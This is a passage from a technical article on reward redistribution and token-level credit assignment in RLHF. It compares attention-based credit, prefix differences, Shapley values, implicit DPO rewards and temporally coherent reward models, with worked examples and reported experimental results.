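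The credits don't seem to need to be very accurate. In one test, Li and colleagues added random noise with the same standard deviation as the token rewards, then adjusted the last token's reward to keep the total unchanged. Training still worked better than with the sparse reward. This is reassuring because prefix differences depend on scores for partial answers. Ordinary reward models learn only from complete answers, and their scores for partial ones are near chance.

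### When does a dense reward leave the best policy unchanged?

Extra rewards along the way can change what a policy learns to do. If a developer added 0.1 points for every sentence, for example, the policy would write more sentences. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved a theorem that describes a safe kind of addition, called potential-based shaping. As Chan and colleagues restate it, a developer can choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward with

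$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, and γ a discount factor, usually 1 for text. Any policy that is optimal for the new reward is then also optimal for the old one.

With γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the additions over a complete answer sum to Φ(end) − Φ(prompt). Φ(prompt) is the same for every answer to the prompt. If Φ(end) is zero for every finished answer, all the totals change by the same amount, so the ranking of answers and the best policy under a KL penalty do not change.

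Prefix differences fit this theorem exactly. Let the potential of an unfinished answer be its prefix score, and let the potential of a finished answer be zero. In the example:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Potential before the sentence | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Potential after the sentence | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Addition | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
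| New reward | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1.2 |

The reward model calculates the potential from the current state alone, which is the prompt plus the text so far. This state contains all the earlier ones, so the rewards satisfy the Markov property, the rule that a reward may depend only on the current state and action, although Li and colleagues describe their rewards as violating it.

Li and colleagues also prove that shaping leaves the advantages unchanged. If V(s) is the expected future reward under the original scheme, the expected future reward under the new one is V(s) − Φ(s). With γ = 1, the advantage of a step is then

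$$r+\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\big[V(s')-\Phi(s')\big]-\big[V(s)-\Phi(s)\big]=r+V(s')-V(s)$$

RED would therefore make no difference with a perfect value function, and can help only while the value function is still inaccurate. A value function that starts at zero under the new rewards produces the same advantages as one that starts at the prefix scores under the old rewards. RED thus gives PPO an initial estimate of the value of each unfinished answer, and training has to correct that estimate if it is bad.

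Under the theorem, redistributing the reward doesn't change the reward model's objective, so the model's mistakes remain. If the reward model overrates long answers, so does the redistributed reward. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing the score more effectively could make overoptimization worse. They saw no more of it with ABC than with ordinary PPO, but hadn't fully explored the question.

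### Does ABC satisfy the theorem?

Chan and colleagues use the same theorem to argue that ABC can't change the best policy. They define the potential as the share of the final score already paid out:

$$\Phi(s)=r(x,y)\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_i$$

where t is the number of tokens written so far. The difference between successive potentials is then αₜ r(x,y), which is the credit that ABC gives.

The theorem requires the potential to be a function of the state, but this one also depends on the rest of the answer, because r(x,y) and the attention weights are computed from the finished text. Suppose two answers to the same prompt begin with the same sentence. If the first answer has a score of 1.0 and an attention weight of 0.5 on that sentence, the potential after the sentence is 0.5. If the second has a score of −1.0 and a weight of 0.2, the potential is −0.2, even though the state is the same.

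Chan and colleagues define the finished answer as the one the current policy would produce from a given state. If the policy always picks the most likely token, there is only one such answer, so each state has one potential. But that potential changes whenever the policy does, and the theorem doesn't cover this case because it compares all policies under a fixed potential. If the policy samples its tokens, as it does during training, even a fixed policy can finish the same first sentence in many ways, so a state can have more than one potential.

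The conclusion about the best policy still holds, for a simpler reason. The attention weights add up to 1, so the credits for a finished answer add up to r(x,y), however ABC divides them. Every policy therefore has the same expected total reward as before, and the same policy is still best. This is also true when w = 1 and ABC redistributes the whole score. Chan and colleagues thought their result would fail in that case, although setting w to 1 gave the highest rewards for film reviews.

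Even when the total is equal, the way the score is divided can distort training. To evaluate a token, PPO normally counts only the rewards from that token onward, on the assumption that a token can't affect earlier rewards. This assumption holds for prefix differences but not for ABC, where the third sentence changes the final score and the attention weights, and therefore the credit given to the first two sentences. PPO leaves out that effect when it evaluates the third sentence.

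Suppose the policy has written the first two sentences and could end the answer in two ways. With ending A, the final score is 1.0 and the attention weight on the third sentence is 0.3. With ending B, the score is 0.8 and the weight is 0.6.

| Reward still to come before the third sentence | Ending A | Ending B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Prefix differences | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| ABC, whole score redistributed | 0.30 | 0.48 |
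| ABC, half the score redistributed | 0.65 | 0.64 |

With ABC, PPO would favor the worse ending because that ending is assigned more of the score. Keeping half of the score at the last token barely restores the right order. Prefix differences preserve both the order and the gap of 0.2 because they subtract the same prefix score from both endings.

Spreading the score evenly has a similar problem with length. Suppose a model has written 100 tokens and could finish with 10 more for a score of 1.0, or with 100 more for a score of 0.8. The remaining reward is 0.09 for the short ending (1.0 × 10/110) and 0.40 for the long one (0.8 × 100/200), so PPO would favor the long ending despite its lower score. If the short ending scored −1.0 and the long one −0.8, PPO would favor the short ending, again the lower-scoring one.

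PPO could avoid these errors by crediting each token with all the rewards in the answer, including those given to earlier tokens. But each token would then get the whole score, as with the sparse reward, so redistributing it would achieve nothing. The methods reduce noise but may introduce bias, which can be a worthwhile tradeoff. In the film review experiments, reward rose steadily as ABC redistributed more of the score, so the benefit of the denser signal outweighed any harm from bias.

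### Does attention show what caused a score?

An attention weight measures how much of one token's information the last layer mixes into another. It doesn't measure whether that information raises or lowers the score. If zᵢ is the vector that token i contributes, and u is the direction in which the final hidden state raises the score, the token's effect through this layer is roughly

$$\alpha_i\,(u\cdot z_i)$$

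Suppose a full stop has an attention weight of 0.6 and its vector has a value of 0.1 in that direction, while the word "not" has a weight of 0.1 and a value of −3. The full stop then adds 0.06 to the score and "not" subtracts 0.3. If the whole answer's score is positive, ABC gives both tokens positive credit and gives the full stop six times as much. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that all of ABC's credits have the same sign, but note that an answer with both good and bad parts should have a score closer to zero, which makes any wrong credits smaller. PPO can also discourage a token with positive credit if the value function predicted a higher return. But the credits still don't show which sentence lowered the score.

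By the last layer, each token's hidden state also contains information from the tokens before it, so a high attention weight on a full stop may mean that the whole sentence mattered. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review that calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but the story "powerful and moving". ABC put much of the credit on the final full stop and almost none on the important earlier words. The paper adds that much of a model's processing takes place in earlier layers, and that researchers dispute whether attention explains a model's output at all.

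ABC's training results are mixed. Chan and colleagues compared it with a version that takes attention weights from the policy instead of the reward model. On film reviews, that version did about as well as ordinary PPO and at most slightly better than spreading the score evenly. ABC did clearly better, so the reward model's attention carried some useful information about sentiment. In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, ABC scored below ordinary PPO on both chat questions and summaries. With Llama 3 on chat questions, it didn't improve on the starting policy, which GPT-4 preferred 52.5% to 28.0%.

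Li and colleagues suggest that the attention weights misled the policy. Their experiments can't confirm this because they didn't test spreading the score evenly over the tokens. If that had also done worse than PPO, the dense reward itself would have been the problem. Changing the answer and scoring it again is a more direct way to find out what caused a score.

### Shapley values

Removing a sentence measures its effect only when all the others are present. In the example, removing the false claim raises the answer's score by 0.4, from 1.0 to 1.4, but adding the claim right after the first sentence lowers the score by 0.8. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, averages a part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added.

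Cao and colleagues use it to divide the reward model's score among tokens, phrases or sentences. Their method, SCAR, gives segment i of an answer with N segments the credit

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

S is a set of other segments and v(S) is the reward model's score for an answer that contains only those segments, with blank spaces in place of the rest. The score of the empty set is defined as zero. Suppose the subsets in the example score as follows:

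| Sentences kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Three sentences can be added in six orders. The second sentence comes first in two of them and changes the score by −0.4 each time. It comes last in two others, again changing it by −0.4. Right after the first sentence its effect is −0.8, and right after the third it is −0.2. The average is

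$$\phi_2=\frac{-0.4-0.4-0.4-0.4-0.8-0.2}{6}=-0.43$$

The same calculation gives 0.62 for the first sentence and 0.82 for the third. SCAR assigns each segment's credit to the segment's last token, and can also leave part of the score at the end of the answer.

An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of segments, which means 7 scores for three sentences but more than a million for 20. Cao and colleagues therefore use Owen values, an approximation that groups neighboring segments and often adds or removes a whole group at once. The number of scores then grows with the square of the number of segments. Longer segments reduce the computation further. For a 1-billion-parameter policy that wrote summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours when each token was a segment and 7 when each phrase was. The two versions reached similar rewards, although Cao and colleagues could run the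 token version only once.

The table shows the average reward of the trained policies on test prompts.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Even spreading | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

SCAR had the highest reward on every task. Language model judges also preferred it to ordinary PPO in 61.2% of comparisons for summaries and 56.3% for dialogue, and to ABC in 60.3% and 54.9%. These gains are smaller than one would expect from the jump in the summary reward. In one run per method on summaries, SCAR with phrases also earned more reward than the other methods for the same GPU time, but SCAR with tokens earned less than ABC. Comparing methods at equal GPU time is fairer because ordinary PPO could use the extra hours for more training.

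Chan and colleagues found that even spreading did worse than ordinary PPO on film reviews and better in dialogue. Cao and colleagues found the opposite on both tasks, even though they built both experiments on the same code. One team measured average reward during training and the other measured the finished policy, which could explain some of the difference, but these experiments don't establish when even spreading helps. For summaries, Cao and colleagues had difficulty reproducing the earlier results and switched to different code.

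Cao and colleagues also say that potential-based shaping guarantees the same best policy, but they prove only that the credits add up to the original score. As with ABC, the credit of an early sentence depends on what the policy writes later. PPO leaves out this effect when it evaluates the later choices, so it can misjudge them.

Another weakness is that the reward model has to score text with gaps, and reward models are less reliable on unusual text. A sentence can also look bad simply because the one it refers to is missing. Prefix differences at least use text exactly as the policy wrote it. Cao and colleagues would ideally have the policy fill in the text around the chosen segments, but they use blank spaces as a practical approximation.

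The credits can also depend on the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores. Suppose the model adds 5 points to every text for this prompt, so the complete answer scores 6.0.

| Method | Original credits | Credits with the extra 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 3.0, 1.2, 1.8 |
| Shapley values | 0.62, −0.43, 0.82 | 2.28, 1.23, 2.48 |
| Prefix differences | 0.6, −0.8, 1.2 | 0.6, −0.8, 1.2 |

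The Shapley credit for the false claim becomes positive because SCAR still assigns zero to the empty set, so whichever sentence comes first gets the extra 5 points. Subtracting the empty answer's score from all the others would fix this, and prefix differences do that automatically.

### Dividing by sentence, then by token

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that dividing a score more finely isn't always better. People usually judge sentences, for example whether a claim is true or a refusal is appropriate. A reward model learns these preferences with some noise, and dividing its score among single tokens may amplify that noise. The paper's method first divides the score among sentences, then makes limited adjustments within each one.

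The first stage measures how sensitive the score is to each sentence:

1. The method makes up to three versions of the answer for each sentence, each with one word of that sentence deleted, and scores them with the reward model.
2. It represents every version of the sentence as a vector. A regression then finds the influence vector vᵢ that best predicts the changes in score from the changes in that representation.
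3. It collects the products of all pairs of influence vectors in a matrix M, with Mᵢⱼ = vᵢ·vⱼ, and looks for positive numbers bᵢ that satisfy

$$b_i\,(Mb)_i=1$$

4. Each sentence's share of the score is

$$r_i=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}\,r(x,y),\qquad u_i=\max\big((Mb)_i,\varepsilon\big)$$

where ε is a small positive number.

The third step comes from Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing a fixed sum among several parties. Chen and colleagues chose it because it gives smooth, symmetric shares, and they note that other rules could work. Most of the extra computation is in the first step, which needs up to nine extra scores for a three-sentence answer and up to 60 for a 20-sentence one. The altered answers are nearly complete, so they should be easier for the reward model to judge than the text with gaps that SCAR uses.

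This calculation can't identify the false sentence either. Every uᵢ is positive, so all sentences get credit with the same sign as the total. A bad sentence may even get the largest share. If the influence vectors are at right angles to one another, the solution is bᵢ = 1/‖vᵢ‖ and uᵢ = ‖vᵢ‖, so a sentence's share is proportional to the length of its vector. That length measures how much the score depends on the sentence's wording, whether the sentence helps or hurts. If the score is twice as sensitive to the wording of the false claim as to that of either other sentence, the credits are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, with the largest going to the false claim.

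In the second stage, a small network turns each token's hidden state into a positive number, and these numbers set each token's share of its sentence's credit. The network trains along with the policy. Multiplying the two shares gives a weight qₜ for each token, and PPO then uses the advantage

$$A_t=A\left[(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{q_t}{\bar q}\right)\right]$$

Here A is the advantage of the whole answer, q̄ is the average weight, and λ sets how far token advantages can differ from A. Clipping keeps extreme weights from dominating. With A = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, a token with twice the average weight gets an advantage of 1.2, and a token with a fifth of the average weight gets 0.48. PPO therefore reinforces every token in this answer, but by different amounts.

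Chen and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on dialogue to compare S2T-RLHF with other methods and with simplified versions of itself. The table shows how often each judge preferred S2T-RLHF and how often they preferred the alternative. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Compared with | GPT-4o mini | Larger reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 53.0%–36.5% | 51.1%–39.5% |
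| ABC | 51.5%–38.0% | 48.7%–43.8% |
| SCAR | 48.1%–43.1% | 45.8%–44.1% |
| Sentence stage only | 54.5%–35.4% | 49.5%–44.6% |
| Token stage only | 48.6%–41.6% | 52.2%–43.5% |

S2T-RLHF won every comparison, but its lead over SCAR was small, especially with the larger reward model as judge. That judge belongs to the same family as the 2-billion-parameter reward model used for training, so the two may share errors.

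These results only partly support the argument for sentence-level credit. According to GPT-4o mini, S2T-RLHF beat the sentence stage alone by about as much as it beat ordinary PPO, and it beat the token stage alone by less. Sentence-level credit by itself therefore doesn't seem to have improved the answers much. The larger reward model, however, ranked the sentence stage alone above the token stage alone.

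Chen and colleagues mainly claim that their method makes training more stable. They report that, under aggressive settings, token-level credit alone was more prone to early instability than sentence-level credit. No method collapsed in the ordinary runs. The full method reached the highest reward but also moved furthest from the reference model, followed by the token stage, the sentence stage and ordinary PPO. Some of its higher reward may therefore come from stronger optimization rather than better credit assignment.

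## Can a model learn per-token rewards from whole-answer preferences?

Attention weights, prefix differences and Shapley values all divide up the score of a trained reward model, which learned only from complete answers. Other methods change the training so that the model learns a meaningful score for each token. They still use ordinary labels, one per pair of answers or one per answer.

### The reward inside a DPO model

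DPO, which trains a policy without a separate reward model, starts from the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective. Solving it for the reward in terms of the best policy π* gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is the constant that makes the policy's probabilities add up to 1. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. What remains is the DPO loss:

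$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

The scaled log-ratio is the implicit reward. In the earlier example with two answers, a one-point gap and β = 1, the best policy gives the answers 73% and 27% of the time, instead of 50% each. Their implicit rewards are log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62, which recovers the one-point gap but not the original zero point.

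A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm turns the implicit reward into a sum:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

Each token now has its own number, which is positive if training made the token more likely at that point in the answer. This is only arithmetic, so it doesn't yet show that the number measures how good the token is.

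### When does a token's log-ratio measure its worth?

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, supply the missing argument. They treat each token as an action a in a state s, with its own reward r(s,a), which may be zero everywhere except at the end. Let V*(s) be the most that any policy can expect to earn from that state onward, after subtracting the KL penalty. If s′ is the state after the token, the best policy is

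$$\pi^*(a|s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

At the optimum, a token's log-ratio equals its reward plus the change in the value function. This is potential-based shaping with V* as the potential, so using the log-ratios as dense rewards gives the same best policy as the original rewards.

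Suppose a policy solves a problem by first choosing method A or B and then writing a result. The reference model chooses each method equally often. Method A leads to the right result half the time, and method B never does. A right result earns 1 point, and β = 1. V* is 0.36 at the start, log(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.62 after choosing A, and 0 after choosing B. Choosing A gets a credit of 0.62 − 0.36 = 0.26, the right result after it gets 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, and choosing B gets −0.36. Choosing the more promising method therefore earns part of the credit, even though the reward comes only at the end.

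The equation can fail if training hasn't reached this optimum. Suppose the only preference pairs compare a right result by method A with an answer by method B. The best policy separates them by 0.26 + 0.38 + 0.36 = 1 point. Another policy could choose A 73% of the time and give right and wrong results equal probability. Its log-ratios would be 0.38 for A, −0.62 for B and 0 for either result. The gap is again 1 point, so the DPO loss is the same, but this policy credits only the method, not the correct result. Comparing a right and a wrong result by method A would reveal the error, but almost all such comparisons are missing for real text.

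Rafailov and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that every language model is the optimal policy for some set of token rewards. But those rewards need not be the ones annotators had in mind. For instance, the flawed policy in the example is optimal for a reward that ignores whether the result is right.

### Process rewards from right and wrong answers

A process reward model scores each step of an answer, and training one normally requires a label for every step. Math-Shepherd labels each step automatically by sampling continuations from it and checking whether they reach the right answer. Labeling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires 80 extra samples.

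In *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) score individual steps without step labels. They train a model on whole solutions, using its log-ratio as the score, and then score each step by summing its tokens' log-ratios. The method works with DPO or with single solutions marked right or wrong. For single solutions, the loss treats σ of the total log-ratio as the probability that the solution is right.

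The team trained these implicit process reward models on 33,000 mathematics problems, with eight solutions to each. In best-of-64 sampling on a standard mathematics test, the models outperformed the team's own version of Math-Shepherd. According to the abstract, they used less than 1/38 of the training data, while the main text describes a 38.8-fold reduction in computation. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training did not improve the models further.

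Yuan and colleagues also prove an identity that holds for any trained model, whether or not it has reached the optimum. If q_t is the sum of the log-ratios up to token t, and r_θ is the model's own score for a complete answer, then

$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}\,\big|\,x,y_{\le t}\right]$$

The running total is a kind of average of the final scores that the reference model's continuations would get, and it lies between their ordinary average and their maximum. Suppose half of the continuations would score 0.2 and half would score 0. With β = 0.05, the value used in the experiments, the running total is 0.17, compared with an ordinary average of 0.10. A few excellent continuations can therefore give a partial solution a high score.

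The identity makes the model's partial scores consistent with its own final scores, so if the model gives high final scores to confident wrong answers, its partial scores will be wrong too.

### Adding token-level terms to preference training

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, try to correct DPO's token rewards with a second opinion from the language model itself. They give the model two prompts, one asking it to rewrite the answer to be better and one asking it to make the answer worse. They then compare the probabilities of each token in the original answer:

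$$\hat r_t=\frac{p_{\mathrm{better}}}{p_{\mathrm{better}}+p_{\mathrm{worse}}}-0.5$$

A token with a probability of 30% under the first prompt and 10% under the second gets a value of +0.25. The training loss includes a term that makes tokens with positive values more likely and tokens with negative values less likely. This term has more weight for pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly, and it shrinks as the policy learns the preference.

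With Llama 3 8B, T-REG beat GPT-4's answers on 40.3% of the difficult questions in the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 35.9% for DPO. The advantage disappeared when the team gave the added term the same weight for every pair, so better token rewards alone don't explain it. In one example, DPO gave positive credit to a wrong answer about the number of dogs, while T-REG gave it negative credit. The paper has only three such examples, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how accurate the token rewards were because they knew of no benchmark for it.

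Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, go further and apply the Bradley–Terry model to single tokens. Their method, TBPO, compares the token at each position in the preferred answer with the token at the same position in the rejected one:

$$P(y_t^+\succ y_t^-)=\sigma\big(S(s_t^+,y_t^+)-S(s_t^-,y_t^-)\big)$$

S is a token's value or advantage under the reference model. The two tokens being compared usually follow different text, so one could score higher simply because the text before it is better. TBPO corrects for this difference in preceding text with a term that is either learned by a small extra network or estimated from the KL divergence.

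A sufficiently flexible model trained with TBPO provably reaches the best policy for a token-level objective. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, Llama 3 8B averaged 70.5 with TBPO, 66.2 with DPO and 67.9 with the best competing token-level method. With Mistral 7B, TBPO led the best competitor by only 1.3 points. These tests measure the finished policy's performance, so they don't show whether training credited the right tokens.

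The proof assumes that whole-answer preferences arise from token preferences in this way. Annotators never compared token 140 of one answer with token 140 of another, and the preferred answer may contain an error at that token. TBPO also multiplies the token probabilities to get the preference between the answers. For two identical answers of ten tokens, each factor is 0.5, so the product is about 0.001, although the preference should be 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues describe their objective as a surrogate for the sequence preference, which seems right.

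### Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026), a paper from Meta, keeps the ordinary scalar head and trains the scores it gives to unfinished answers. The method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), aims to make the score after any token equal the expected final score, given the text so far.

Let r_k be the score after token k and r_K the final score. TCRM adds two losses to the Bradley–Terry loss, for both answers in each pair:

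$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lookahead}}=\sum_{k<K}\big(r_k-\mathrm{sg}[r_K]\big)^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}=\sum_{k\le K}\big(r_{k-1}-\mathrm{sg}[r_k]\big)^2$$

The first pulls every partial score toward the final score, and the second pulls each partial score toward the next one. The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, means that training treats the later score as a fixed target and adjusts only the earlier one. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by making the final score less accurate.

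The lookahead loss leads to an expectation because of a basic property of squared error. If the final score Z varies and the model must predict it with a single number m, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-m)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(Z)+\big(\mathbb{E}[Z]-m\big)^2$$

The first term doesn't depend on m, so the best prediction is the mean. If the same opening leads to answers that score 3, 1 and −1, the best prediction for the opening is 1.

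The smoothness loss leads to the same result, which we can see by working backward from the end of the answer. The score one token before the end should be the average of the final scores that can follow, weighted by how likely each one is. The score two tokens before the end should be the weighted average of those averages, which is again the expected final score. The same argument applies at every earlier token.

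These are also the two standard ways to train a value function when the only reward comes at the end. Monte Carlo learning, like the lookahead loss, compares each estimate with the final outcome. Temporal-difference learning, like the smoothness loss, compares each estimate with the next one. The final outcome is a noisier target, but the next estimate may be wrong. Unlike in ordinary value learning, TCRM's final score is also still being learned.

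Almost every long prefix occurs only once in the training data, so there are no repeated outcomes to average. A model that memorized its data could minimize the lookahead loss by giving each prefix the final score of the answer it came from. The partial scores become useful estimates of the expected final score only if the network generalizes across similar prefixes.

### How well do the partial scores work?

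Nikulkov trained several kinds of reward model on a public dataset of 80,000 preference pairs, keeping a tenth for testing. The table shows how often each model ranked the preferred answer higher when given the complete answers and when given only the first half of each.

| Starting model | Method | Full answers | Half answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Standard | 83.9% | 48.0% |
| | Implicit (DPO) | 78.2% | 73.6% |
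| | TCRM | 84.2% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | Standard | 90.3% | 52.0% |
| | Implicit (DPO) | 83.0% | 77.8% |
| | TCRM | 90.4% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | Standard | 93.5% | 60.1% |
| | Implicit (DPO) | 82.6% | 78.3% |
| | TCRM | 93.6% | 88.9% |

TCRM greatly improved the ranking of half answers without losing accuracy on complete ones. The implicit model was better on half answers at the two smaller sizes but much less accurate on complete answers at every size. It was trained with different software and a lower learning rate, so tuning may explain some of that gap. The abstract describes TCRM's gain as a rise from 50% to 88.9%, but the standard model of the same size already reached 60.1%.

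The added losses need small weights. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, raising the smoothness weight to 10, a hundred times its usual value, lowered accuracy on complete answers from 92.6% to 87.3%. Scores for partial answers are also less accurate on unfamiliar data. A TCRM model trained on the 80,000 pairs ranked 84.6% of half answers correctly on the same kind of data, 71.1% on another general dataset and 58.0% on one about helpful and harmless assistants. Its accuracy on complete answers fell by a similar amount.

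In one example, the prompt is to list the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the answer gives 10 where it should give 8. TCRM's score falls sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovers because the later numbers are right. The standard model's scores jump around throughout the answer.

The partial scores only approximate the expected final score. If they were exact, the remaining change in score would be uncorrelated with the current score. Nikulkov found a positive correlation, so answers with high partial scores tended to finish even higher than predicted. The score also often jumps by a large amount at the end-of-answer token, partly because an unfinished answer could still add a mistake or correct one.

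### Finding the wrong step

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Its F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one. Nikulkov trained a version of TCRM on mathematical solutions labeled only by whether the final answer was right.

| Model | Labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ABC on Llama 3.1 8B | Whole answers | 24.7 |
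| Implicit (DPO), Llama 3.1 8B | Whole answers | 43.2 |
| TCRM, Llama 3.1 8B | Whole answers | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Steps | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | Steps | 78.3 |

TCRM had the best average among the models trained on whole answers, though its lead over the implicit model was small. Its average fell to 23.7 when it was trained on the general preference dataset. Step labels seem to provide information that whole-answer labels don't. The larger model's size can't explain the difference, because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored almost as high, although that model started from a network specialized in mathematics. Two other step-labeled models, built on the same Llama 3.1 8B as TCRM, scored only 28.4 and 26.6, so step labels alone don't guarantee a high score.

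### One network for reward and value

Since TCRM already estimates the expected final score, the same frozen network can provide both the reward and the value estimate in PPO. With 8-billion-parameter models, using one network for both reduced peak GPU memory by 27%, from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes, and time per training step by 19%, from 66.4 to 54.1 seconds. A standard value function also needed 20 to 30 steps to become accurate.

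The evidence on quality is less direct for this version. A separate reward model gave its policy scores similar to those of ordinary PPO, but the language model judge evaluated a different version, which trained a small LoRA adapter for the value estimate. The LoRA version's policy won 33.7% of comparisons and lost 34.3%, with no detectable difference in quality. The LoRA version saved as much memory but took 2% more time per step.

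These runs are also a weak test of the partial scores. With the chosen PPO settings, a token's advantage is the final score minus the value estimate for the text before it. An error in that estimate adds noise but doesn't systematically favor one next token over another. The policy could therefore have learned well even if the differences between partial scores had been poor rewards.

### Do implicit rewards generalize as well?

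Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which use a scalar head. They started from three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, trained each on one of three preference datasets, and tested on held-out pairs and five other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons on the held-out pairs, which is close to chance, and in more than 90% off-distribution. The implicit models' accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

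The difference affected the policies too. Lin and colleagues trained a policy with DPO, then used either the explicit or the implicit reward model to label its new answers for further rounds of DPO. After two rounds, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

On RewardBench 2, Nikulkov found much larger gaps for some models. With Qwen3 32B, the standard reward model scored 73.4 and the implicit one 52.0. But with Qwen3 0.6B, the implicit model scored higher, 35.5 to 22.4.

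One proposed explanation is that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) reject this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit model classified 99.3% of new cases correctly and the explicit one 98.0%, yet the implicit model couldn't produce a single correct route.

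Their proof shows how this is possible. To score right answers δ above wrong ones, the implicit model needs to multiply their probability by at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, that is a factor of 7.4. If the reference model produces a right answer once in a billion attempts, the implicit model may produce one only about seven times in a billion.

Razin and colleagues argue that implicit reward models generalize worse than explicit ones because they depend more on the exact words. Suppose "Yes" is preferred to "No" in the training pairs, and the test pair is "Sure" and "Nope". In a simplified case with one-token answers and a frozen network beneath the output layer, DPO raises the output value of "Yes" and lowers that of "No". The values of "Sure" and "Nope" don't change, so their implicit rewards remain equal and the model can't rank them. An explicit model scores the hidden state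 after the whole answer. That state may be similar for "Yes" and "Sure", so the learned preference can carry over to the new words.

With longer answers, the effect can reverse. Making one phrase more likely takes probability away from other phrases that could appear in the same place, including those with the same meaning. In one experiment, explicit and implicit reward models were trained to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. Both ranked these answers perfectly, but on paraphrases the explicit models were right 100% of the time and the implicit models only about 2%. The hidden states could change in this experiment, so the problem isn't limited to the simplified proof.

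Six larger comparisons, using models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, supported this explanation. Explicit models were more robust than implicit ones when a language model paraphrased or translated the answers. When the test moved from general chat to mathematics or code, implicit models did as well or better. This may also explain Lin and colleagues' results, since most of their datasets differed in wording but covered similar kinds of chat and summaries.

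*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* separates writing from scoring because combining them may cause instability and inaccurate credit assignment. The Hamiltonian cycle result shows that a model can score well without learning to write well, but it doesn't show that training one network for both is harmless.

### Many token rewards fit the same preferences

A whole-answer preference depends only on the total reward of each answer. Suppose two sets of token rewards, r and r′, give every complete answer the same total. Let Φ(s) be the difference between their running totals up to state s. Then at every token

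$$r'(s,a)-r(s,a)=\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Φ is zero at the prompt and at the end of every answer, so the two sets of per-token rewards differ only by potential-based shaping. Conversely, any choice of Φ for the unfinished answers leaves each answer's total reward unchanged. Even unlimited whole-answer comparisons would therefore leave the value of Φ undetermined for every unfinished answer.

The example with methods A and B shows how far apart the resulting credits can be:

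| Rule | Choosing A | Right result after A | Wrong result after A | Choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only at the end | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
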